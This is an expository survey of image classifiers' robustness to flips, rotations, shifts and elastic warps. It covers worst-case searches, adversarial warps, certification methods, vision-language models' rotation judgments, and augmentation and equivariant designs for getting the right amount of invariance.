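A horizontal flip lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and a vertical flip lowers it by 24 to 30. Flips cause no blur or blank corners, and an upside-down cat is still a cat, so nearly all of the drop probably comes from real errors.

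The gap between the two flips probably has two causes. Developers routinely add horizontally flipped copies to the training data but rarely add vertically flipped ones. Mirrored scenes also look much like other photographs, as Lin and colleagues' flip-detection results suggest. A vertical flip puts the sky at the bottom and turns animals upside down, which few photographs show.

The accuracy figures don't separate the effect of training on flipped images from the effect of the scenes in the photographs. An experimenter could separate the two by training one network without flips and another with both horizontal and vertical flips. If the network trained without flips still tolerated horizontal ones, the scenes would be enough to explain the result.

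A half turn combines a horizontal flip and a vertical flip. Since the horizontal flip barely lowers these networks' accuracy, a half turn would probably lower it about as much as a vertical flip does.

### Sensitivity to warps relative to noise

A classifier's outputs can move a long way before its answer changes. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, measure that movement directly. They write f(x) for the list of numbers that the network computes for image x, one number per class, and define relative stability as

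R = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖².

The bars denote the length of a vector. The image τx is a smoothly warped copy of x, and x + η is a copy with random noise that changes the pixel values as much as the warps do on average. An R of 1 means that warps disturb the network as much as noise does, while an R of 0.01 means that the squared change in its response is a hundredth as large under warps as under noise.

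The warps are sums of random sine waves that vanish at the image border and have a maximum frequency. Petrini and colleagues set the strength of the warps so that the typical displacement is about one pixel. With much smaller displacements, the result depends on the interpolation method.

As a worked example, suppose that warps move a network's outputs by a squared distance of 0.04 and noise moves them by 4. R is then 0.01. For 15 kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, Petrini and colleagues found that

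test error ≈ 0.2 × √R,

which here gives 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 percent. An R of 0.04 would correspond to an error of 4 percent. The correlation between R and test error, both on a logarithmic scale, was 0.97. Before training, R was close to 1 for every network. Training brought it down to between 0.01 and 0.1 for good modern networks, but not for simple fully connected ones.

The test error in this formula is the error on ordinary images, so R does not predict accuracy on warped ones. A low R can also come from greater sensitivity to noise. Suppose network A has a sensitivity of 0.1 to warps and 1 to noise, while network B has sensitivities of 0.2 and 20. A then has an R of 0.1 and B has an R of 0.01, although warps disturb B twice as much. Similarly, in the experiments, networks consistently became more sensitive to noise with more training data, while their sensitivity to warps rose in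 some cases and fell in others.

R also correlated less strongly with test error on other collections, at 0.94 for pictures of clothes, 0.81 for photographs of house numbers and 0.75 for MNIST. For the house numbers, sensitivity to warps alone correlated slightly better, at 0.87. R is therefore less useful for certifying that a classifier can handle warped digits than for studying why some networks learn better than others. It is also computed without labels, so it treats a warp that turns a 1 into a 7 as one the network should ignore.

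### Naming a rotated picture and judging its rotation

Vision-language models can answer questions about both what a rotated picture shows and how far it has been turned. Naming the object calls for invariance to rotation, but a perfectly invariant classifier discards the information about the angle that is needed to judge the rotation. A model can therefore be robust to rotation even if it is poor at judging it.

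Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, showed models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. The table gives the share of true rotated copies that two models recognised:

| Pictures | Angles | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 90°, 180°, 270° | 99.0% | 85.3% |
| Sketches of objects | 90°, 180°, 270° | 84.8% | 73.2% |
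| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 10° to 90° | 70.2% | 55.1% |
| Printed English letters | 10° to 90° | 53.4% | 78.6% |
| Handwritten English letters | 10° to 90° | 39.1% | 37.0% |

Both models did far worse on written characters than on photographs, but the angles also differed, so the type of picture may not explain the whole gap. The comparison between photographs and sketches is fairer because both used the same angles. In that comparison, the models lost 14 and 12 points.

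Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on familiar content rather than on geometry. GPT-5.2's results only partly fit this conclusion, because it recognised more rotated characters from the 50 scripts, many of them rare, than rotated English letters. It was also more likely to answer yes for those scripts, and wrongly accepted 19 percent of the pairs that showed different characters, compared with 5 percent or less for English letters.

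For the smaller models, it is even more important to report recognised copies and wrongly accepted pairs separately. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" almost every time, so it recognised 0.5 percent of the rotated photographs and never accepted a false pair, yet its accuracy was 50 percent. The difficulty may come partly from how models interpret the question. When the prompt included two solved examples, GPT-5.2 recognised 85 percent of rotated Malayalam characters instead of 34 percent, with only slightly more false acceptances. The same examples did not help Gemini 2.5 Pro.

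All six models correctly named the object in every pair of photographs when choosing from seven options. But each pair included the original picture as well as the rotated one, so a model could have named the object from the original. A proper test of naming would show only the rotated picture.

Niu, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *RotBench*, did show a single photograph, and asked whether someone had turned it counter-clockwise by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These are the results for the 50 photographs that people also judged:

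| | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 99% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 41% | 81% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 50% | 72% | 40% |
| o3 | 100% | 45% | 70% | 48% |

A model that detects when a photograph is on its side but picks the direction at random would average 50 percent over the two sideways positions. GPT-5 averages exactly 50 percent, and the other two come close. The human scores are somewhat inflated because Niu and colleagues discarded photographs that at least two of the three people had misjudged, but that cannot explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

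Combining a model's answers about several rotated copies of a photograph can be more accurate than relying on a single answer. Niu and colleagues rotated each photograph into all four positions, asked the older model GPT-4o to identify the rotation of each copy separately, subtracted the known extra rotation from each answer and took the majority result. This raised its accuracy on photographs turned by 270 degrees from 21 to 86 percent. The method takes four queries per photograph and works only when the possible angles are known.

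RotOutBench, by Wang and colleagues, instead tests whether a model can predict how a string would read after a half turn. The models in the other two studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the failures may no longer occur. To test a newer model, someone would have to repeat the naming and judging questions and score each kind separately.

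## Searching for the worst deformation and proving there is none

Average-case accuracy can stay high even when nearly every image has some small rotation or shift that makes the classifier fail. Worst-case accuracy counts an image as correct only if the classifier is right under every deformation in the allowed range:

worst-case accuracy = average over images x of the minimum over deformations T of [f(T(x)) = y(x)].

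The bracket is 1 if the equation holds and 0 otherwise, so a single failure makes the minimum 0. The label y(x) is that of the undeformed image, so the formula assumes that no deformation in the range changes the label.

Suppose that two classifiers each read ten digits at ten angles and that each makes ten mistakes:

| | Where the mistakes fall | Average accuracy | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
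| Classifier A | All on one digit | 90% | 90% |
| Classifier B | One on each digit | 90% | 0% |

The difference matters even without an attacker. A camera that follows a moving object records it from many angles in a few seconds, and would soon reach an angle at which classifier B fails.

The range usually contains infinitely many deformations, so testers put bounds on worst-case accuracy. For each image, they search for a deformation that causes an error. The share of images for which the search finds none is an upper bound, because a better search might find more errors. The share for which they can prove that no deformation in the range causes an error is a lower bound. If a search finds errors on 300 of 1,000 images and proofs cover 550 of the others, worst-case accuracy is between 55 and 70 percent, and 150 images remain undecided.

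### Searching rotations and shifts

Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching for the worst combination of a rotation and a shift. They limited rotations to 30 degrees and shifts to 3 pixels, or 24 pixels on ImageNet. The grid search tried every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for a total of 775 per image. The random search tried ten combinations and kept the worst. The gradient search started from a random combination and took 200 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the network's loss, a measure of how bad its answer is.

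| Accuracy | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeformed images | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random combination | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient search, 200 steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random combinations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On MNIST, the network is right 94 percent of the time under random deformations, but the grid search finds a deformation that causes an error for almost three quarters of the images. The gap is larger for a network trained to resist small changes in pixel values, which scores 88.0 percent under random deformations and 1.2 percent under the grid search.

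The gradient search did worse than ten random tries on all three collections. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its 200 steps did about as well as a single random choice. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift to find out why. The plots show many low peaks, and a search that always climbs stops at the nearest one. MNIST has fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the search has no direction to follow.

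The angles that cause errors do not form one continuous range. A classifier may be right at 10 and 14 degrees and wrong at 12, so testing only the largest permitted rotation is not enough.

Rotations and shifts do more damage together than separately. On MNIST, the grid search finds errors on 29 percent of the images with rotations alone, 10 percent with shifts alone, and 74 percent with both. At least a third of the images are therefore misclassified only when the two are combined. The grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.4 percent on ImageNet when the images had a black margin to keep their content in the frame, so lost content does not explain the low scores.

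The chance that random tries find an error depends on the share of deformations that cause one. If that share is q, k tries find an error with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. Ten tries succeed 89 percent of the time when q is 20 percent, but only 10 percent when q is 1 percent. Engstrom and colleagues found that most images failed at only a few points of the grid, while a significant fraction failed at 20 percent of the points or more.

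Even the grid gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Its angles are 2 degrees apart, and on ImageNet its shifts are 12 pixels apart, although a shift of one pixel can change a network's classification. Trying every whole-pixel shift with every whole degree would require testing 49 × 49 × 61, or about 146,000, combinations per photograph.

### Predicting the effect of a combination

A tester can save time by predicting which combinations of rotation and shift are dangerous before running the network on them. Bounja and Sakat showed that, because of interpolation, adding the separate effects of the rotation and the shift on the classifier's scores gives wrong predictions even for very small deformations.

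Blur is the cause, because it amounts to half the distance moved times the local curvature, whatever the direction. Suppose a small rotation moves the content at one pixel 0.3 pixels to the right and a shift moves it 0.3 pixels to the left. Each alone adds a blur of 0.15 times the curvature, so adding the two gives a predicted blur of 0.30 times the curvature. If the program applies both in one step, the content at that pixel does not move and there is no blur.

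Bounja and Sakat derived a formula that takes the joint movement into account. In a search on CIFAR-10, the combinations selected with this formula changed the network's answer in 51 cases, compared with 41 for combinations selected by adding separate effects. Bounja and Sakat also predicted whether the answer would change for 16,384 deformed versions of 256 photographs. Adding separate effects was wrong 11.97 percent of the time, and the joint formula 10.23 percent. Measuring the effect of a small step in each combined direction was wrong 10.00 percent of the time, but took more computing time. The method helps choose candidates for a search, but Bounja and Sakat do not present it as a certificate, because the formula describes the start of a movement and gives little information about larger ones.

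### Searching elastic warps

Searching a grid is impractical for elastic warps. A warp of an MNIST digit is described by 1,568 numbers, and a grid with only two choices for each would contain about 10^472 warps. Gradients become useful because one calculation gives the best direction in which to change all the numbers at once, and a search with so many directions available is less likely to get stuck.

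Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, searched for a warp that makes a network choose a particular wrong class, called the target. Their program minimises

(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, or 0 if that is negative) + 0.05 × roughness.

The first part reaches zero when the target class wins. Roughness is the sum of the lengths of the differences between each arrow and its neighbours. If one arrow is 1.5 pixels long and all the others are zero, it differs by 1.5 from each of its four neighbours. The sum counts each pair twice, so the roughness is 12 and the penalty is 0.6. The program would choose this warp only if it narrowed the gap between the scores by more than 0.6. Shifting the whole digit by 3 pixels has no penalty because all the arrows are the same. The formula therefore favours smooth warps but sets no limit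 on how far they move the content.

This search made the network choose the target class for at least 99.9 percent of the images on three MNIST networks and about 99 percent on two CIFAR-10 networks. On versions of the networks trained to resist changes in pixel values, it succeeded 28 to 50 percent of the time. Two standard attacks on pixel values succeeded at most 9 percent of the time on the MNIST networks trained this way.

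Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 people an original photograph and its warped version for two seconds, then asked which looked more realistic. People chose the warped one 47 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The test measured only realism, so a 4 warped into a neat 9 could pass it even though the digit had changed.

In their tests, averaging each pixel with its neighbours before classification restored the right answer for 45 to 80 percent of the warped images. When the search took the averaging into account, its success rate returned to nearly 100 percent. Testing a defence therefore requires running the search against the complete system, including any preprocessing.

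ADef, the method of Alaifari and colleagues, looks for a small warp directly. Let the gap be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the right one, which is negative while the classifier is right. The search then repeats these steps:

1. For each pixel, multiply the effect of its value on the gap by the slope of the image there. The result, d(p), is the direction in which moving the content raises the gap fastest.
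2. Set the arrows to v(p) = −gap × d(p) / Σ|d|², where the sum runs over all pixels. If the gap changed in exact proportion to the arrows, this would be the field with the smallest sum of squared lengths that closes it.
3. Smooth the arrows with a Gaussian filter and rescale them so that the predicted change stays the same.
4. Warp the image, and start again if the classifier is still right.

Suppose the gap is −2 and only two numbers in the field affect it, with d = (3, 1). The sum of squares is 10, so the arrows are 2/10 × (3, 1) = (0.6, 0.2). The predicted change is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = 2, which exactly closes the gap. The real change differs somewhat from the prediction, so the search needs four to seven rounds on average.

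The image has no slope in blank areas, so d is zero there, and before smoothing the arrows are concentrated along the edges of strokes and objects. Alaifari and colleagues counted a search as successful if no arrow was longer than 3 pixels. The search succeeded on at least about 99 percent of the images that each of four networks had classified correctly. The longest arrow averaged 1.1 to 1.2 pixels on MNIST and about 0.6 on ImageNet.

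Smoother warps have to be larger, and fewer of them succeed. These are the results for Inception-v3 on ImageNet, with the average taken over successful searches:

| Smoothing width (pixels) | Success rate | Average longest arrow (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 86.7% | 0.96 |
| 8 | 67.5% | 1.17 |

Some of the failures in the last row are warps that changed the classifier's answer but exceeded the 3-pixel limit. Alaifari and colleagues suggest that this limit may be too strict for very smooth fields on large photographs.

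On MNIST networks trained to resist changes in pixel values, ADef's success rates were only 7 and 20 percent, well below those that Xiao and colleagues reported for their search. A success rate depends on the search and its limits as well as on the network. The networks differed, and their method has no equivalent of ADef's 3-pixel limit, so the figures do not show which search is stronger.

### Elastic attacks in ImageNet-UA

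ImageNet-UA adapts the search by Xiao and colleagues to larger photographs by smoothing the arrows with a Gaussian filter. In the benchmark's 2019 version, Kang, Sun and colleagues used a smoothing width of about 3 pixels on photographs 224 pixels wide and limited the arrows before smoothing. Because smoothing only averages the arrows, the same limit holds afterwards. The current version takes up to 100 gradient steps per photograph. Kaufmann and colleagues report these accuracies at its middle strength:

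| Network | Undeformed | After the elastic search |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 4.4% |
| Swin-base | 85.3% | 31.4% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | 86.3% | 42.5% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-large) | 86.1% | 42.6% |

Nearly all of the loss in accuracy comes from searching for the worst warp. In a separate test on 1,000 photographs, ResNet-50 still had an accuracy of 62.8 percent when the warps were left at their random starting values. Kaufmann and colleagues also compared gradients with a random search that ran the network 1,000 times per image. Averaged over all eight of the benchmark's alterations, accuracy was 74.1 percent after the random search and 7.2 percent after the gradient search. This is the opposite of what Engstrom and colleagues found for rotations and shifts. Only one of the eight alterations is a warp, so the averages do not give the exact gap for warps alone.

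A tester who cannot calculate a network's gradients can use warps made for another network, though these are weaker than warps optimised against the network itself. Warps optimised against ResNet-50 reduced the accuracy of a small ConvNeXt-V2 from 82.1 to 69.0 percent, while random warps reduced it to 75.2 percent.

The 42.6 percent figure for DINOv2 under warping is an upper bound, and a stronger search might lower it considerably. When the experimenters used the same kind of gradient search to attack pixel values, 15.3 percent of the model's answers survived. A stronger combination of attacks reduced this to 0.0 percent, but lowered the accuracy of a specially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9 to 33.8 percent. The experimenters did not run an equally strong search over warps.

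### Bounding every pixel

Some deformations produce so few images that testing them all is a proof. A flip produces one image, and whole-pixel shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction produce only 49. Rotations with bilinear interpolation are harder because the angle varies continuously, which produces infinitely many images.

Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve this by enclosing all those images in a simple region. Their method, DeepG, splits the range of angles into parts and calculates limits on every pixel's value for each part. A separate program, the verifier, then carries these limits through the network layer by layer and checks whether the right class is guaranteed to score highest.

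The simplest limits are a lowest and a highest value for each pixel, but they don't capture how the pixels change together. Suppose that one pixel rises from 0 to 1 as the angle grows while another falls from 1 to 0, so that they always add up to 1. A classifier that is right whenever their sum is above 0.5 is then right at every angle. But with separate limits of 0 and 1, the verifier must also allow for an impossible image in which both pixels are 0, so the proof fails.

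DeepG instead limits each pixel by straight lines that depend on the angle. Balunović and colleagues give an example for one pixel of an MNIST digit and angles φ from 0 to 45 degrees, or 0 to 0.785 radians:

| Angle φ (radians) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| First line, 1.07 − 0.90φ | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
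| Final line, 0.97 − 0.90φ | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.34 |

The lower limit takes three steps:

1. The program calculates the pixel's value at a few sampled angles and finds the line that stays at or below all of them while leaving as little space as possible. Here that is 1.07 − 0.90φ.
2. The line may be too high between the samples. At φ = 0 it gives 1.07, which is more than full ink. The program therefore searches the whole range for the largest excess. It uses a limit on how fast the pixel's value can change, so that it can rule out whole stretches of angles without testing every point. The result is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
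3. The program lowers the line by 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10. The final line, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is below the true value at every angle in the range.

The upper limit works in the same way. The proof accounts for interpolation because the program applies the lines to the interpolated values.

The verifier can fail to find a proof even when the classifier makes no mistake. The lines leave some space around the true pixel values, so they also allow images that no rotation produces, and the verifier may be unable to rule out a mistake on one of those. At φ = 0.4, for example, the final line allows values down to 0.61, although the pixel's value is 0.92. Splitting the range into smaller parts brings the lines closer to the true values but takes more computation.

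*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses limits made of several straight pieces and reports verifying a considerably larger share of cases. The pixel in the example stays near full ink up to about 0.4 and then fades quickly, so an upper limit with one nearly flat piece and one steep piece fits it better than any single line.

Speed is the main obstacle to this kind of proof. Balunović and colleagues say that calculating the pixel limits takes only a small part of the total time for a certificate, but *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) calls earlier verifiers exceedingly slow because of that step. Both may be right, since the 2022 paper deals with training, which would require calculating new limits for a great many images.

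Researchers have also worked on larger networks. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces the GeoRobust method and uses it to compare popular ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, scaling and shifting. The comparison ran on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

### Smoothing over random rotations

Another approach changes the classifier to make the proof easy. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier that rotates each image by many random angles, runs the network on every copy and returns the most common answer. The angles follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network used alone.

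Let p be the share of random turns for which the network gives the winning answer, and suppose that every other answer together makes up the remaining 1 − p. If two turns in a row always equalled one turn by the sum of the angles, the smoothed classifier would keep its answer for every rotation smaller than

r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies. Fischer and colleagues give a slightly more general formula that treats the runner-up separately.

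If σ = 20 degrees and p = 0.95, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the certified range is 20 × 1.645, or 32.9 degrees in either direction. Turning the image before the random rotations shifts the bell curve of angles to one side. In the worst case, all the angles that give other answers lie on that side, beyond 32.9 degrees. A turn of 32.9 degrees moves the centre of the curve to the edge of that region, so the winning answer gets half of the random rotations. Any smaller turn leaves it with a majority.

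The program has to estimate p from a sample, so the certificate holds with a stated high probability. If all of 1,000 random turns give the same answer, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9 percent confidence. With that bound, the certified range is still about 49 degrees.

Interpolation breaks the assumption that two rotations in a row equal one rotation by the combined angle. Two rotations blur an image more than one does, so the network may classify the results differently. A certificate for an image that arrives already rotated therefore doesn't reliably apply to the upright original, because rotating the image back doesn't restore the original.

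Fischer and colleagues repair the proof by limiting the damage:

1. They calculate an upper bound E on the difference in pixel values between two successive turns and a single one. The bound holds for all but a small share ρ of the random turns.
2. They make the network's answer on each turned copy insensitive to changes in pixel values up to E. To do this, the program adds random noise to the copy many times and takes the most common answer.
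3. They reduce p by ρ before calculating the range.

With ρ = 0.03, the certified range in the example becomes 20 × Φ⁻¹(0.92), or 28.1 degrees. Interpolation has reduced it by almost 5 degrees and also increased the computation needed. If a program adds noise 100 times to each of 100 rotated copies, it runs the network 10,000 times to classify one image.

The certificate's guarantee depends on how E is found. A tester who has the original image can calculate E directly, and the certificates for a whole test set then give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. A deployed system has only the rotated image, so Fischer and colleagues calculate bounds on every original that could have produced it and use the worst case. This gives a guarantee for the individual image, but it takes more time and usually gives looser bounds. As a compromise, they also estimate E from training images, which gives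 a guarantee that holds for a new image with a certain probability.

They certified rotations of up to 30 degrees for half the inputs from Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer and broader classes. At the time, methods that bound every pixel could not handle networks as large as ResNet-50 or datasets as complex as ImageNet.

TSS, published in 2021, also applies random smoothing to transformations such as rotations and shifts. *GSmooth* (2022) points out that TSS and the method of Fischer and colleagues both depend on transformations with a simple mathematical structure, and aims to cover more complex ones. DeformRS extends the idea to elastic warps by adding the random numbers to the displacement field.

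### When a proof certifies an error

Searches and certificates both compare the classifier's answers with a label that is supposed to stay the same over the whole range. For a 6, this holds at 10 degrees and fails at 180. Suppose that 100 images of a 6 look like a 6 up to 90 degrees and like a 9 beyond that, and that a tester allows rotations of up to 180 degrees:

| | Classifier that reads each image correctly | Classifier that always answers 6 |
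|---|---|---|
| Search for an answer other than 6 | Succeeds on all 100 images | Fails on all 100 images |
| Proof that the answer is always 6 | Impossible | Succeeds on all 100 images |
| Reported worst-case accuracy | 0% | 100% |
| Worst-case accuracy with correct labels | 100% | 0% |

The search should give an upper bound and the certificate a lower bound, but the search result is 100 points too low for the first classifier and the certificate is 100 points too high for the second. The certificate's mathematics is correct, but it proves that the second classifier labels an upside-down 6 as a 6, which is an error.

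A wider certified range is therefore not always better. Suppose we smooth the first classifier with σ = 45 degrees. About 95.4 percent of the random turns of an upright 6 stay within 90 degrees, so p is 0.954 and the certified range is 76 degrees. More sampling cannot extend the range past 90 degrees, because the smoothed classifier correctly changes its answer there. A certified range of 120 degrees for a 6 would be evidence of excessive invariance.

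Engstrom and colleagues rotated images by at most 30 degrees, which is far too little to turn a 6 into a 9, but they did not have independent readers check that every image kept its label. Searches over elastic warps are more likely to change the label, because they look for any warp that makes the classifier prefer another class, and one such warp is one that makes the digit look like that class. For one 9, ADef needed a maximum displacement of only 0.57 pixels to get the answer 4, but 2.53 pixels to get the answer 1. Alaifari and colleagues also noticed that the search had curved the top of one 4 slightly, making it look more like a 9. On photographs, raters failed to label 8 percent of ImageNet-UA's warped images correctly, so some successful attacks may use images that people cannot classify either.

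The remedy for rotations is to set a separate range of angles for each class, based on how people read the rotated digits, and to prove the new label where the class changes. If readers accept a 6 rotated by up to 30 degrees and call it a 9 between 150 and 210, a verifier can try to prove that the classifier answers 6 over the first range and 9 over the second. For a classifier that always answers 6, the first proof would succeed and the second would fail. Readers disagree about the angles between the two ranges, so there is no single label to prove there.

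## Training classifiers for the right amount of invariance

A classifier needs enough invariance to recognize slightly tilted digits, but not so much that it labels an upside-down 6 as a 6 rather than a 9. Developers can adjust the amount by changing the training images or the network's design, or by turning each image upright before classifying it.

### Deformed copies with the old label

The most common method is data augmentation, which adds deformed copies of the training images. Each copy normally keeps the label of its original, so a deformation that changes the correct label produces a mislabelled example.

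Suppose a program trains a classifier on seven-segment digits and flips each image horizontally with probability q. A figure that looks like a 5 is then either an unflipped 5 with the label 5 or a flipped 2 with the label 2. If the two digits are equally common, a share q of these figures has the label 2. At q = 0.1, a well-trained classifier still predicts 5, but with only 90 percent confidence. At q = 0.5, a common setting for photographs, the two labels are equally frequent, so the classifier can do no better than chance at telling 2s from 5s.

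A flipped 4 labeled 4 does less harm, because no other digit looks like it. The classifier learns to recognize backward 4s, which is useless unless it is later given such images.

*The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) proves that if an augmentation changes some labels and a network still fits every augmented example perfectly, the network has learned something other than the true labels. The developer can avoid this by leaving out the augmentation or correcting the labels. For example, a flipped 2 from a seven-segment display is a valid extra example if it is labelled 5. No fixed rule gives the new label for a flipped handwritten digit, so leaving out the flip is safer.

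### How one class's copies harm another class

Balestriero and colleagues studied random crops, which enlarge a randomly chosen part of a photograph to fill the frame. This shifts and scales the picture and pushes the rest of it out of view. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and lowered the smallest permitted crop from 100 to 8 percent of the picture. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "academic gown" fell from 62 to 40 percent. Random crops also lowered accuracy on "barn spider" from 68 to 46 percent. These figures are averages over 20 training runs, so the drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

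Their explanation is that crops preserve the label better for some classes than for others. Six trained networks could recognise some classes from 8 percent of the picture, but their accuracy on others began to fall when about half the picture was left. This test measures what networks can recognise, which may differ from what people can. Changed labels can't be the only cause of the harm, because weight decay also harmed some classes, and it discourages large weights without altering the images.

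Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the detrimental class-level effects of data augmentation*, found that part of the harm from strong crops came from ambiguous labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class. On the 50 classes that strong crops harmed most, average accuracy fell by 5 points with the original labels, but by only 1 point when any suitable label counted as correct. Counted this way, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest crops.

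The rest of the harm comes from overlap between classes. A crop of a car may show only a wheel, but its label is still "car". The network then learns to classify photographs of wheels as "car", which lowers its accuracy on the "wheel" class.

This explains why accuracy still fell as before when Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping images in the classes that cropping had harmed. They had stopped cropping the images of wheels, but the misleading examples came from cropped images of cars. Kirichenko and colleagues instead looked for classes that the network increasingly gave as wrong answers. For each of these classes, they chose the crop limit that minimised the total number of images wrongly put in the class or wrongly left out of it.

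| Training | All 1,000 classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong crops for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Mild crops for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No crops for the harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Milder crops for 50 classes that attract errors | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The last method recovers almost half of the accuracy that mild crops would recover on the harmed classes, and lowers overall accuracy by only 0.1 points. The gain may be slightly smaller on new photographs, because Kirichenko and colleagues chose the 50 classes from errors on the validation images and probably measured accuracy on those same images.

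Digits can have the same one-sided problem. A 2 with a loop at its foot can look like a 6 after a half turn, but few half-turned 6s look like a 2. Adding half-turned 2s to the training data would therefore lower accuracy on 6s, and the remedy is to stop turning the 2s. A developer who looked only at accuracy per class would see the drop on 6s and might change the 6s instead, so it is important to check what the classifier mistakes 6s for.

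*Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) presents a method, based on a two-player game, meant to even out augmentation's effects across classes automatically. It reports a smaller increase in the spread of accuracy between classes on the datasets tested.

### Elastic filters and attribution regularisation

Elastic warps are useful in training, as Simard and colleagues showed with handwritten digits. Gulshad and colleagues put the warps into the network instead of the training images. Their network applies each filter in several slightly rotated and scaled versions, multiplies each version's response by a learned factor and keeps the largest result at every pixel. On CIFAR-10 they replaced only the first layer of a ResNet-152 and compared the result with ordinary augmentation:

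| Network | Unwarped | Milder warps | Stronger warps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5% | 87.2% | 82.2% |
| Trained on warped copies | 92.1% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Elastic filters | 94.5% | 90.1% | 85.6% |

Training on warped copies gives the best accuracy on warped images. With this training, stronger warps lower accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 9.0 for the elastic filters and 10.3 for the ordinary network. Most of the elastic filters' advantage over the ordinary network also appears on unwarped images. Part of that advantage may come from selection, because Gulshad and colleagues chose the layer and settings by accuracy on the unwarped test images.

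On STL-10, another dataset, training on warped copies made one network more robust to warps but not the other two. The elastic filters helped all three, so the CIFAR-10 result does not settle which method is better.

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train a network to base its answer on the same parts of an object before and after a deformation. Their program finds the regions of the original image that best support the answer, then adjusts the network so that the matching regions of the deformed image also best support it. On ImageNet this raised ResNet-50's mean accuracy over four kinds of deformation by 0.55 points and ConvNeXt-B's by 0.33. ConvNeXt-B became slightly worse on rotated and cropped photographs, and both networks lost up to 0.3 points on undeformed photographs.

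These gains are small. ResNet-50's accuracy on rotated photographs rose from 67.7 to 68.3 percent, still far below its 80.2 percent on undeformed ones. The method also assumes that the deformation preserves the label. Using it with horizontal flips on display digits would teach the network to find evidence for a 2 in an image that now shows a 5.

### Group convolutions

A group convolution rotates the filter as well as sliding it across the image, and computes a response for every combination of position and angle. With four angles spaced 90 degrees apart, it produces four feature maps from one set of weights.

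Suppose the four versions of a filter give the responses 9, 2, 5 and 1 at the centre of an image. Turning the image by 90 degrees shifts their order to 1, 9, 2 and 5, so the layer is equivariant. Later layers combine responses from different angles in the same way, so they can detect a loop below a stem whichever way the whole digit faces.

To make the final answer invariant, the network keeps only the largest of the four numbers. The largest value is 9 for both images, so the network can no longer distinguish them. A network that keeps all four numbers in order can still distinguish a 6 from a 9.

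Weiler and Cesa compared many built-in symmetries on upright MNIST digits, with 12,000 training images and 50,000 test images. The rotations in each network were evenly spaced, so four rotations means quarter turns. These are the error rates when the final answer was invariant to the whole set of symmetries:

| Number of rotations | Rotations only | Rotations and flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no turning) | 0.82% | 0.98% |
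| 2 | 0.87% | 1.05% |
| 3 | 0.80% | 0.94% |
| 4 | 0.99% | 1.69% |
| 6 | 0.84% | 1.00% |
| 8 | 0.89% | 1.64% |
| 12 | 0.89% | 1.67% |
| 16 | 0.95% | 1.68% |
| 20 | 0.94% | 1.69% |

The error changes unevenly as symmetries are added. Weiler and Cesa attribute this to pairs of digits that particular symmetries relate. A half turn, which roughly turns a 6 into a 9, is in the set only when the number of rotations is even. The diagonal flip that relates 4 and 7 requires both flips and quarter turns, so it is in the right-hand column only when the number of rotations is a multiple of 4.

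The right-hand column fits this explanation well. All five multiples of 4 have error rates between 1.64 and 1.69 percent, and the other four entries are between 0.94 and 1.05 percent. The left-hand column fits less well, because the network with six rotations includes the half turn but has one of the lowest error rates.

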